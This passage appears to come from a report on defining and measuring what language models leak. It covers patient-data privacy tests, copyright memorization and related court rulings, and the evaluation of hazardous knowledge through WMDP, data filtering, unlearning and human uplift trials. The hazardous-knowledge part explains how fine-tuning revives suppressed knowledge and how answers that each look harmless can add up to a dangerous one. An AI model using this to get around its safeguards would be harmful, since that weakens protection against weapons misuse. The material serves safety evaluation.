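| 5 | Fine-tune the model further on unrelated text and repeat the extraction and diagnosis tests | Either one now fails |

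The test with invented patients comes first because it takes little work and its result is hard to dispute. Guessing would get about 100 answers right and reach 120 in fewer than one in a hundred tests. A failure means the model has learned individual patients' conditions, so the hospital can stop testing.

The extraction threshold assumes an attacker who makes a million tries at one passage. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a passage with a lower probability per try has less than a 5% chance of appearing. Someone also has to read the passages that the test flags. With 20,000 control notes, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 1 in 20,001, or about 19 false alarms among the 380,000 training notes.

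For membership, the hospital has to decide how much a positive result may reveal. Suppose a neighbor thinks there is a 2% chance that Maria was a patient, and the hospital wants a positive result to raise this to no more than about 5%. The true-positive rate can then be at most 2.6 times the false-positive rate. A diabetes clinic would want a stricter limit, because membership would reveal the diagnosis. Testing at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be better still, but with 2,000 controls the result would depend on just two people wrongly identified as members.

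A model that passes every test may still expose someone. If it guesses about 10% of the controls' diagnoses correctly, two standard errors is 1.9 percentage points. The diagnosis test could therefore miss a leak affecting 38 of the 2,000 patients from the training data, or around 700 across the hospital. The EDPB's standard has to hold for each of them. The tests also don't cover relatives who appear in a patient's notes, such as a sister whose asthma is part of Maria's family history, and passing them doesn't mean the hospital was entitled to train on the notes. Health data have special protection under the GDPR, and the EDPB's opinion on AI models doesn't address those rules.

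Future attacks are the worst problem. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymized data periodically, and says that data become personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. If a hospital learns that this has happened with model weights it has already published, it can do little about it.

Only differential privacy would limit future attacks as well. With the patient as the unit, an ε of about 0.95 and a tiny δ would guarantee the 2.6-fold limit on membership tests at every false-positive rate. But the model might then be useless, since even ε = 8 seemed to stop a model from learning in one of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments.

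If the hospital can't get both privacy and usefulness, it would do better to keep the model internal, where regulators may accept lighter testing. It could also share the weights with a single research institute under a contract that forbids identifying patients. The EDPB treats such a contract as a supplement to technical protections, not as equivalent to a legal ban.

### Inferred traits and false statements

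Suppose the hospital's model passes, and an insurer pastes in Maria's public posts and gets the answer that she probably has type 1 diabetes. That answer is personal data in the insurer's hands because it is information about an identifiable person, and the definition covers deduced information as well as recorded information. The insurer needs a lawful reason to produce and keep it.

However, the answer doesn't make the model's weights personal data. The anonymity test covers people whose data helped train the model, and the EDPB notes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about other people. The GDPR can therefore apply to what users do with a model even if the model itself is anonymous. High accuracy on attribute inference tests makes such uses more harmful but doesn't determine whether the GDPR applies to them.

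The model might also falsely say that Maria has epilepsy. If it says this about every resident of Ostby, an observer learns nothing about her, and any sound measure of leakage gives zero. Her employer may still believe it and take her off driving duties. The GDPR can apply here too. The EDPB counts inaccurate details that a model arrives at statistically among the personal data someone might obtain from it. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concludes that a user who gets wrong information about themselves from a chatbot can ask the operator to correct or erase the output, but can't demand accuracy from the model itself.

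Reducing leakage can make this problem worse. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training can lead a model to make more false claims. A hospital therefore needs to count separately how often the model makes a specific claim about a named person, how often the claim is wrong, and how often the model declines to answer. Deleting Maria's notes wouldn't fix a false diagnosis, because the model can generate one even for someone who isn't in its training data. The developer has to either train the model to decline or block such answers in the product.

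## Choosing a definition for copyright

Data protection law can apply to a statement about Maria Lind however a model words it. Copyright law protects wording and other creative choices, not facts. Model output stating that Maria takes insulin therefore doesn't infringe copyright, even if the information comes from her clinic's letter, whereas reproducing a chapter of a novel may well infringe even though it reveals nothing private. A test of copyright risk has to measure different things from a privacy test, and the right measure depends on the kind of work.

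### What copyright protects

Copyright covers original expression, meaning the creative choices in how an author tells, arranges or depicts something. It doesn't cover facts, ideas or methods. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a cookbook. Copyright can protect its text and photographs, but anyone may use its cooking methods.

In the United States, a copyright owner who alleges copying has to prove that the other side had a reasonable opportunity to see the work (access) and that the new work is substantially similar to it. Someone who writes a similar story without having seen the original hasn't infringed. If the work was in a language model's training data, access is usually the easier part to prove.

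Before courts compare two works, they filter out whatever copyright doesn't protect, including stock elements such as the castle in a medieval fantasy. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that the scope of protection depends on how much expression is left. A work with little left gets thin protection, which covers only identical or nearly identical copies, while a work with a lot left gets thick protection, which can also cover a version in different words.

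Suppose a newspaper reports, "Fire gutted the Ostby ferry terminal before dawn on Tuesday, but the night crew escaped unhurt." A model later writes, "The night crew got out safely when the ferry terminal in Ostby burned down early on Tuesday." The two sentences share only facts, so the model's version probably doesn't infringe, even if the model learned about the fire from that newspaper.

With a novel, by contrast, a model's output could infringe without sharing a sentence with the original. In an earlier example, a model turned Tess's dawn trip to the lighthouse into a story about Ivo, who crosses a bay to a signal tower. Rewriting one sentence this way probably copies only an idea. But if the model rewrote every chapter this way, and kept the family's relationships, the order of the revelations and the characters' peculiar habits, the result could infringe.

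The amount of protected expression varies within both news and fiction. A long magazine profile usually contains more creative choices than a fire report, and a formulaic thriller may contain fewer than you'd expect from its length. Protection can also change over time. Haviv and colleagues note that expression can lose protection when it becomes an industry standard, and that a character can gain protection as the author develops it.

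### Three places to look for a copy

A developer, a model and a user can each be involved in copying the same novel, and the copies raise separate legal questions.

| Possible copy | How it arises | Most useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the training set | The developer collects and prepares files | The developer's records |
| In the weights | Training leaves the text recoverable from the model | Extraction tests by someone who has the weights |
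| In the output | The model generates the text, or something close to it, for a user | Comparison of outputs with the protected parts of the work |

The copy in the training set exists whether or not the model memorized any of it. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, but the extraction test found almost none of it in the weights. Finder could complain about the copy in Meta's training set, but the test would give him little support for a complaint about the model. Conversely, a developer may have a license to train on a novel but not to show its text to users.

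### Are the weights a copy?

If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, making the model infringes copyright unless a defense applies, even if no user ever sees the text. Lemley and Cooper point out that a company would then make another copy by downloading the model to its own server. This matters most to developers who publish their weights.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that, legally, a memorized work is in the model. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes their definition, under which a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. US law defines a copy as a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. The format doesn't matter, and on this view weights are just another format, like the ones and zeros on a hard drive. The US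 Copyright Office has also said that weights can hold copies, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no cases for this.

Haviv and colleagues reply that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. Models also memorize things that copyright doesn't protect, such as phone numbers, and an image model can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that matches no picture in its training data. Both points seem right, and they are good reasons not to treat an extraction rate as an infringement rate.

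Haviv and colleagues' argument about the weights is more debatable. They compare a model to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. The encrypted file contains as much information as a readable one, but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can recover the work from it. An ordinary PDF reader can open a file without knowing what is in it, whereas researchers who extract a book from a model usually prompt it with passages from that book. Haviv and colleagues conclude that such extraction shows that a model holds information about a work, but not that it holds a copy.

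This objection is fair against tests whose prompts contain the answer, but much weaker against a test that scores only the continuation and compares it with text the model never saw. In that case, as Lemley and Cooper say, the recovered text doesn't come from the prompt. The prompt does work somewhat like a key, but anyone who owns the book has it.

Lemley and Cooper offer a better comparison, with Microsoft Word. A user can produce all seven Harry Potter books with Word, but only by typing them in, so nobody would say that Word contains them. If a book is already stored as a file, the user needs only the file name to retrieve it. The main question is therefore how much a user has to supply to obtain the work.

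Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take this practical approach and find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. Llama 3.1 70B can produce essentially all of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening, and gives the same result each time, so a court would probably find a copy. For Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the same procedure produced plausible new prose instead of the book. Other works fall between these and take hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably holds the ingredients of such a work rather than a copy, because if one attempt in a thousand produces the work, nobody would say that the model also stores the other 999 texts.

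Lemley has represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including two discussed below, but had no clients in the field as of July 2026. He and Cooper call their conclusion tentative and find it unsatisfying as policy. It also sets a much higher bar for what counts as a copy than Cooper's earlier article with Grimmelmann, because a passage can be far too probable for coincidence and still be very hard to extract. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code* but will produce much less of it in 100,000 tries, so the book could count as a copy under the earlier article's standard but not under Lemley and Cooper's.

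The number of tries needed to extract a passage by random sampling can also mislead. A passage with a 0.1% chance of being sampled may still be the most likely continuation of its prompt, because the remaining probability is spread over a vast number of other texts. Beam search will often return such a passage on the first attempt, so a tester who reports only sampling results could describe a book as hard to extract when a different decoding method would produce it immediately.

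### What courts have decided

The strongest support for treating weights as copies is the Munich Regional Court's November 2025 ruling against OpenAI, in a case about song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, the court held that memorizing lyrics in the weights reproduces them, even if they exist there only as probabilities. It also held that the EU exception for text and data mining doesn't cover this reproduction, and that the operator, not the user, is responsible for the copying. Lemley and Cooper described the ruling as under appeal in their 2026 article.

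The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, and The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* adds that it may not produce close imitations of six well-known German songs without permission. The court found infringement in the training, the model and the outputs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy. A second ruling from the same court is weaker support than a similar ruling from a different court would be.

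The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, and noted that the weights don't directly store the pixels of the training images. The two courts disagreed about what counts as a copy, but they also had different evidence. Lemley and Cooper stress that the London court was considering images and a different model. It is therefore unclear how an English court would rule on a language model that outputs lyrics on request.

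US courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights can be copies of the works it was trained on. In 2025, federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, a flexible US defense that permits some copying without permission. Neither judge ruled that the models' outputs were lawful. Haviv and colleagues explain that the plaintiffs hadn't produced enough evidence that the outputs infringed. The judge in *Kadrey* suggested that authors might win by showing that AI-generated books would flood the market for theirs, but the plaintiffs had presented no evidence of this. Earlier in 2025, another court had rejected a fair use defense from Ross, a legal research company that trained a competing product on Thomson Reuters' material.

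The next major ruling will probably come from New York, where newspapers and book authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2025, the court refused to dismiss claims that some outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works, but it didn't decide whether they were. Judge Sidney Stein is now considering whether the training was fair use. Sag says in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. The US government has supported the companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on November 2, 2026.

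Even if a US court found copies in the weights, fair use might excuse them, so the parties also argue about how extraction should affect the fair use analysis. Sag, a copyright scholar, argues that a court should ask whether a model ordinarily reproduces protected expression, and that what determined researchers can extract matters little. On that view, the best evidence is a propensity test like Barmina and colleagues', which measures copying in response to everyday prompts.

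Liu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models reproduced long passages from novels, suggest that easy extraction could harm the market for the originals, for example by letting people avoid a paywall. Authors Alliance, a group that represents authors who favor wide access to their work, answers that an isolated passage doesn't compete with a book, any more than the short snippets in Google Books do. That argument is persuasive for a novel but less so for a news article, since a reader may have wanted only three paragraphs of it.

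### Near access-freeness

A developer might prefer a mathematical guarantee to a case-by-case argument. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed one in 2023, called near access-freeness. It compares the real model, p, with a "safe" model trained without access to a copyrighted work c. The real model satisfies the definition if, for every such work c, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_c(y | x)

Suppose the safe model has a probability of 10⁻¹² of writing something substantially similar to a page of a novel. If k is 10, the real model's probability is at most about a thousand times that, or 10⁻⁹. If k is 40, the limit is about a trillion times that, which allows a probability of 1, so the guarantee is useless.

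One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If the novel is in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that novel. The developer then combines the two models by giving each output the lower of its two probabilities and scaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model that saw the novel gives a memorized page a probability of 0.9, and the other model gives it 10⁻¹². If both models spread the remaining probability over other outputs in the same proportions, the lower of the two probabilities for each output add up to about 0.1. Scaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by about ten, so the page gets a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, and k for this prompt is about 3.3.

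Cohen proves that this method can fail completely. Suppose the model that saw the novel gives the page a probability of 1. For every other output, the lower of the two models' probabilities is then zero. The lower probabilities therefore add up to 10⁻¹², all of it from the page, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives the page a probability of 1. The combined model outputs the page every time. The original theorem still holds, because it lets k vary with the prompt, and here k is about 40.

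The proof uses a training method that files each work under its unprotected ideas, so the user doesn't need to know any of the text. Cohen suggests that a request for rhyming advice about making one's way in life could return the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

Requiring the same small k for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because the guarantee covers each answer separately and leakage can add up over thousands of answers. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip. With k = 1, the real model may double the probability of an answer from one half to 1, so it can reveal the entire training dataset to a user who asks for it one bit at a time. With k = 0.1, the probability of the correct answer can rise only to about 54%, but the user can still recover each bit by repeating the question and taking the majority answer.

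Near access-freeness was meant to provide provable protection, but these models satisfy the definition while leaking everything. No sensible developer would build them, and Cohen accepts that the definition may still be useful in practice. Cohen also describes some experimental evidence of weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models. Repeated prompting with a picture's original caption raised the rate of infringing output from 0.40% to 13.64%. The version they attacked differed from the original algorithm, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

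### Clean-room protection

Cohen's alternative is based on a practice in the computer industry. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but doesn't let them see the original. If their product turns out similar, they created it independently.

The definition imagines the same user working in two settings. In the real one, the model has trained on the full dataset. In the clean room, the developer has first removed a copyrighted work c and everything derived from it. Two numbers describe the risk:

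- β limits the user's chance of copying in the clean room. For every choice of c, the chance that the user produces something substantially similar to c, or to any other copyrighted work that the dataset gives no access to, must be at most β.
- κ limits the chance that the same user copies any copyrighted work in the real setting.

A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who meets the limit β in the clean room also meets the limit κ in reality. The guarantee covers a careful user who would have written something original if the model had never seen the work. Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it isn't covered, because they would copy in the clean room too. The definition applies to what the user finally produces, after any number of prompts, so it avoids the flaw that lets near access-free models leak one bit at a time.

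Differential privacy implies this protection if the dataset is what Cohen calls golden, meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. Removing a work then removes at most one record, which is the change that differential privacy limits. If the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works, the guarantee holds for

κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Ignoring δ, the formula gives these limits:

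| Copyrighted works | ε | β | Highest chance of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.005% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.4% |
| 200,000 | 5 | 10⁻⁹ | 3.0% |
| 200,000 | 5 | 10⁻⁶ | No useful limit |

Cohen's example has 200,000 works and ε = 5. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk, which by the formula requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A best-selling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below anything Cohen considers achievable. (The article gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ for these two cases, which don't follow from its formula.) These limits are pessimistic, though, because the proof adds up the risks for every work, and a wedding toast won't resemble most of them.

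Meeting the golden condition is harder than ordinary deduplication. A popular novel appears in translations, fan fiction and reviews that quote it, and a developer would have to find all of these and keep only one. Licensing doesn't help, because a licensed adaptation still contains the original's expression. Cohen thinks building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and building one large enough to train a general-purpose model is hopeless.

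The unit of privacy also has to match the work being protected. VaultGemma's guarantee covers short sequences, so it offers no useful clean-room protection for a whole novel. A developer who wanted that protection would need to treat each work as one record, probably while fine-tuning on a small, carefully checked collection.

The user's side is also difficult because nobody, including the user, can measure β. Cohen's practical proposal doesn't require measuring it. The developer would pay when a user unwittingly copies a work that appears too often in the training data. In court, experts could check how often the work appears.

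Some legal scholars object that no such guarantee can capture copyright. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a single record even if the record is in the public domain or contains only facts, and it fails to protect expression that appears in many records. Cohen agrees, and aims only for a condition strong enough to prevent copying, even though it would also prevent some lawful uses.

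### An evaluation framework built on EU law

A formal guarantee does not define "substantially similar". *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* describes PSALM, a framework that tries to measure such similarity under EU law, which protects the author's "own intellectual creation". A judge model compares an output with a source text and scores six kinds of similarity: writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scene sequence and fictional world. It also gives four scores for whether the output might qualify as parody, pastiche or quotation, and whether the similarity comes from stock elements.

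Each score combines several narrower judgments. For characters, distinctive traits get more weight than a role such as "mentor", since many fantasy novels have a mentor. The researchers chose the weights themselves, guided by case law and literary theory. Some of that case law is American, so the framework is less purely European than its description suggests.

The researchers checked the scores on 50 invented pairs of texts, and for each score, at least 92% of the results were close to the intended value. This shows that the judge model follows its instructions, but a court might still disagree with its scores. The researchers say that legal experts still need to validate them.

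They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on about 500 passages of old Dutch literature. On one set of English passages, the average style score rose from 0.18 to 1.00 and the content score from 0.21 to 0.99. They conclude that the model had appropriated style as well as wording. But the scores for literal overlap also rose, from 0.05 to 1.00. The model was reciting the passages, and a recited passage has the same style, characters and plot as the original.

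The results after unlearning are more useful. The researchers trained the model to forget some of the passages, and it stopped reproducing them verbatim. Average style and content scores fell to roughly 0.2 to 0.35, but the judge still rated some outputs as very similar or nearly identical in their characters or fictional world. A search for copied text would miss these outputs, so PSALM is a reasonable way to select outputs for a lawyer to read. A high score for style alone should carry little weight, because copyright generally doesn't protect style.

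### Testing for a novel

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether an open model infringes the copyright in one of its novels. It could proceed in this order:

1. Establish that the novel was in the training data, from the developer's records if possible and otherwise from a long extracted passage.
2. Run near-verbatim extraction on the whole book, with a later book by the same author as the control. Use beam search as well as sampling, and report separately how much the model has memorized and how much someone could extract with a stated effort.
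3. Ask for stories based on the novel's premise without naming the book or its characters, and score the results for plot and character. Do the same with comparable novels published after the model's training, because some similarity will come from the premise.
4. Give the closest matches to readers who know the genre, and ask what the stories still share once they disregard stock elements.
5. Repeat the literal and non-literal tests with everyday prompts on any finished product that uses the model, to find out how often ordinary users would see a copy.

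The extraction results bear on whether the weights are a copy, and the stories bear on whether outputs infringe. The rate under everyday prompts is the most relevant figure for Sag's version of the fair use argument. If extraction finds nothing, the publisher should still test the stories, because the CopyBench results showed that a model can stop copying text but still copy events and characters.

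### Testing for a news archive

A newspaper should begin by sorting its archive. It should remove agency reports, press releases and long quotations, which usually belong to someone else. It should also separate out columns, essays and long features, which are creative enough to justify the tests used for a novel. The rest is mostly factual reporting, which has thin copyright protection.

Near-verbatim extraction is the first and most important measure for those reports. Articles the newspaper published after the model was trained make good controls, once the tester removes background paragraphs reused from older stories. The newspaper also has to account for the size of its archive, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% could produce about 10,800 false alarms across 10.8 million articles. A random sample is enough to estimate the overall rate, and a lawyer can then examine the longest matches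 individually.

Testing the chatbot with web search on and off would be more useful than scoring the reports for shared events, since two accurate accounts of the ferry terminal fire are bound to describe the same events. If the chatbot reproduces an article only when search is on, the text probably came from its context, and the result doesn't show whether the weights hold a copy.

The newspaper should still keep a separate count of answers that paraphrase the main findings of an exclusive story. Such answers probably don't infringe on their own. But Sag, who largely supports the developers' fair use argument, accepts that using extracted information to build a direct substitute for a particular source could count against them in court. A lawful paraphrase could therefore help a newspaper challenge the copying done in training.

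## Choosing a definition for hazardous knowledge

Copyright law lets anyone use facts, but some facts can help people build weapons or attack computer systems. A tester checking whether a model reveals such knowledge has no particular person or author to protect. The knowledge may already be in public journals and textbooks, and the harm depends on what someone can do after reading the model's answer.

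The definitions that work for Maria Lind's letter are therefore poorly suited to hazardous knowledge. A model that recites a page of a public textbook has reproduced memorized text, but it gives readers nothing they couldn't find in a library. Membership inference could show that the developer trained on the textbook, but that hardly matters for this purpose. Differential privacy still lets a model learn what thousands of documents agree on, which includes most established technical knowledge. Fact disclosure comes closest, but it requires tracing a fact to particular documents, and the danger of a fact doesn't depend on which document it came from.

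### Four definitions

Researchers and developers use at least four other definitions. Opening a certain kind of safe without the combination will serve as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill.

| Definition | What the tester counts | What the test can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A forbidden output appears | Replies that a judge classifies as instructions for opening the safe | Whether the instructions work, and whether the reader could have found them elsewhere |
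| The model answers test questions correctly | Right answers to questions about safes | Whether people can get the knowledge out of the model and use it |
| An observer's belief in the right answer rises | How much more probable the right answer seems after reading the replies | Steps that take practice, tools or money |
| People succeed more often (uplift) | Safes opened with the model, compared with safes opened using other resources | Rare successes, and people unlike those in the trial |

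The definitions can give different results for the same model. If a model writes confident instructions for opening a safe but gets one step wrong, a test for forbidden outputs counts a leak, even though a burglar who follows the instructions will fail. Another model might answer 90% of the questions about safes correctly but help burglars little. If 22 of 100 novices open the safe with its help, and 20 of 100 do so with a search engine, the model has raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.1.

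Checking for forbidden outputs is still the most practical choice for a filter in a live product, because the filter has to decide on each reply immediately and can't run a trial first.

### Scoring a change in belief

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, object to judging replies one at a time, because harmless-looking answers can add up to a dangerous one. They measure how much an observer's belief in the right answer to a harmful question has changed after all the replies. If the observer gives the right answer a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, then

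leakage score = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)

The logarithm alone would depend only on the ratio of the two beliefs. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but an observer who ends at 0.009 still almost certainly has the wrong answer. Multiplying by the final belief separates the two cases:

| Belief before | Belief after | ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) | Leakage score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
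| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The last row is an observer who more or less knew the answer already, so the model gets little of the blame.

If a question has several dangerous answers, the tester adds up their scores and ignores the harmless answers. Mutual information would also count cases where an observer became certain of a harmless answer. An observer who is confident in a wrong answer is not a problem for a developer worried about weapons.

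Glukhov and colleagues used a small language model as the observer in their experiments and gave it multiple-choice questions, so they could treat the probabilities it assigned to the answers as its beliefs. This makes the score quick to compute. But a model choosing among four listed answers is a poor substitute for a person who has no list, and even a person who is sure of the right answer may not be able to act on it.

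### What limiting this leakage costs

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that limiting the expected score makes a model less useful to honest users. One result concerns a simple defense that returns the model's reply with probability t and a blank otherwise:

t = limit on leakage ÷ worst leakage from any single reply

If the limit is higher than the worst leakage, t is 1. Suppose the worst reply would have a leakage score of 2 and the developer sets a limit of 0.1. Then t is 5%, and an honest user loses 95% of the model's usefulness on every prompt where the developer applies the defense.

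The limit gets much stricter if it covers a series of replies. If the replies are independent given what the observer already believes, the bound on 50 of them is 50 times the bound on one. Keeping the total below 0.1 would then require a limit of 0.002 per reply, at which the defense would return one reply in a thousand.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. A blank has to be worthless to the honest user and uninformative to the observer. The developer also has to know in advance both the harmful questions and the worst score across all prompts and starting beliefs an observer might have. That score may be very large, because it has no upper limit as the starting belief approaches zero.

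Their other result applies to every defense that keeps leakage below the limit, including those not yet designed. Usefulness here means the information an honest user gains about their own question, again for an assumed set of starting beliefs. This gain can be much larger than the limit only if the honest question is largely separate from the harmful one, or if the replies steer the observer toward a harmless conclusion. A manufacturer who asks how burglars open its safes can therefore learn little more than a burglar could, but someone who asks for a bread recipe may lose nothing. The theorem shows an unavoidable loss for people whose legitimate work needs the same knowledge as the crime, not that a safe model has to be useless in general.

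### A question set that stands in for danger

The best-known test questions are in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers biology, chemistry and computer security. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes the biology part as four-option multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, about knowledge that relates to biological threats but is harmless in itself. Because the questions are harmless, researchers can publish the test, but a high score shows only that a model knows material close to the dangerous kind, not that it could help anyone do harm.

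A model can also score well without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore made two stricter versions. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. The other has 1,076 questions, and the tester never shows the model the list of options but compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer separately.

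### Models that never saw the material

The same researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The model trained without that text is the baseline, like a model trained without Maria's letter, but with a whole subject removed instead of one document. The difference in scores shows how much the other model learned from that text.

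Their strictest filter, which they set to remove too much rather than miss something, removed between 8% and 9% of the documents, many of them probably ordinary biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without answer options, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

Filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge when trained on up to 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added only after training could withstand. But even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original biology questions, barely above the 46% from always choosing the longest answer. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can work, but we can infer little from it about how well filtering would work on a far more capable model.

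*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a later study in which filtering reduced the targeted knowledge more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. It also discusses Evo 2, a model trained on genetic data, whose developers left some viral data out of its training. Other researchers found that further training could improve some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. But nobody can say how much protection the filter had provided, because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison.

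Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that someone puts in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it, so the model probably adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires someone to find, understand and combine dozens of passages.

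### Why a refusal or a failed test doesn't show ignorance

A refusal is evidence about a model's behavior, and the same model may answer a different prompt. Some scoring rules don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. In one test in Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a model working alone scored zero for either. Of the participants who used models in that study, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

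Low scores after unlearning are also hard to interpret. The model may have lost the knowledge, it may still have it but no longer produce it, or the procedure may have damaged its general ability to answer questions. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports that three versions of one unlearning method cut an open model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65% to about 26–27%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 58% to 40–41%. A model that knew no biology would score much higher than 27% on the WMDP questions by choosing the longest answer, so part of the drop probably reflects general damage.

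Further training can reveal knowledge that a model retains but no longer shows. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. At first this lowered scores about as well as filtering did. Then they trained the models a little more on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The scores of the circuit-broken models soon recovered, while those of the filtered models didn't change. The articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

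For this reason, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses a stricter standard: an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. It tested image classifiers and found that existing methods left much of the information in the models' internal representations. The details may not carry over to language models, but *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about them. Methods that train a model to refuse held up less well against attempts to recover the knowledge than methods that train it to prefer other answers. Removing what a model learned in its original training remains difficult.

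Few developers can apply the stricter standard after a model has been trained. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* calls retraining a large language model for comparison impractical, and uses the original model as its reference instead. This comparison can show that a score fell, but not whether it fell to the level of a model without the knowledge. Without a retrained model, a tester can still sample many answers, vary the format of the questions, and repeat the test after further training on unrelated text. If the knowledge never appears, the developer can claim only that these tests did not recover it, not that it is gone.

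### Trials with people

Uplift is the most direct of the four definitions because it measures what people achieve. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the term implies that people improve, which the evidence doesn't always support, and doesn't specify what a study compares.

Recent trials differ widely in what they compare. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and the study by Zhang and colleagues both compared novices using models and the internet with novices using the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)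 compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* | 153 | Hands-on laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Internet only | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
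| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans, which experts scored | Internet only | Material uplift in one of four domains |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | A written plan | The model Kimi K3 | Median score of zero in both groups |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based studies and laboratory work. A person can know what to do and still fail to do it in the laboratory.

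In the laboratory trial, only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With so few completions, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the organizers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for these people and these models, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

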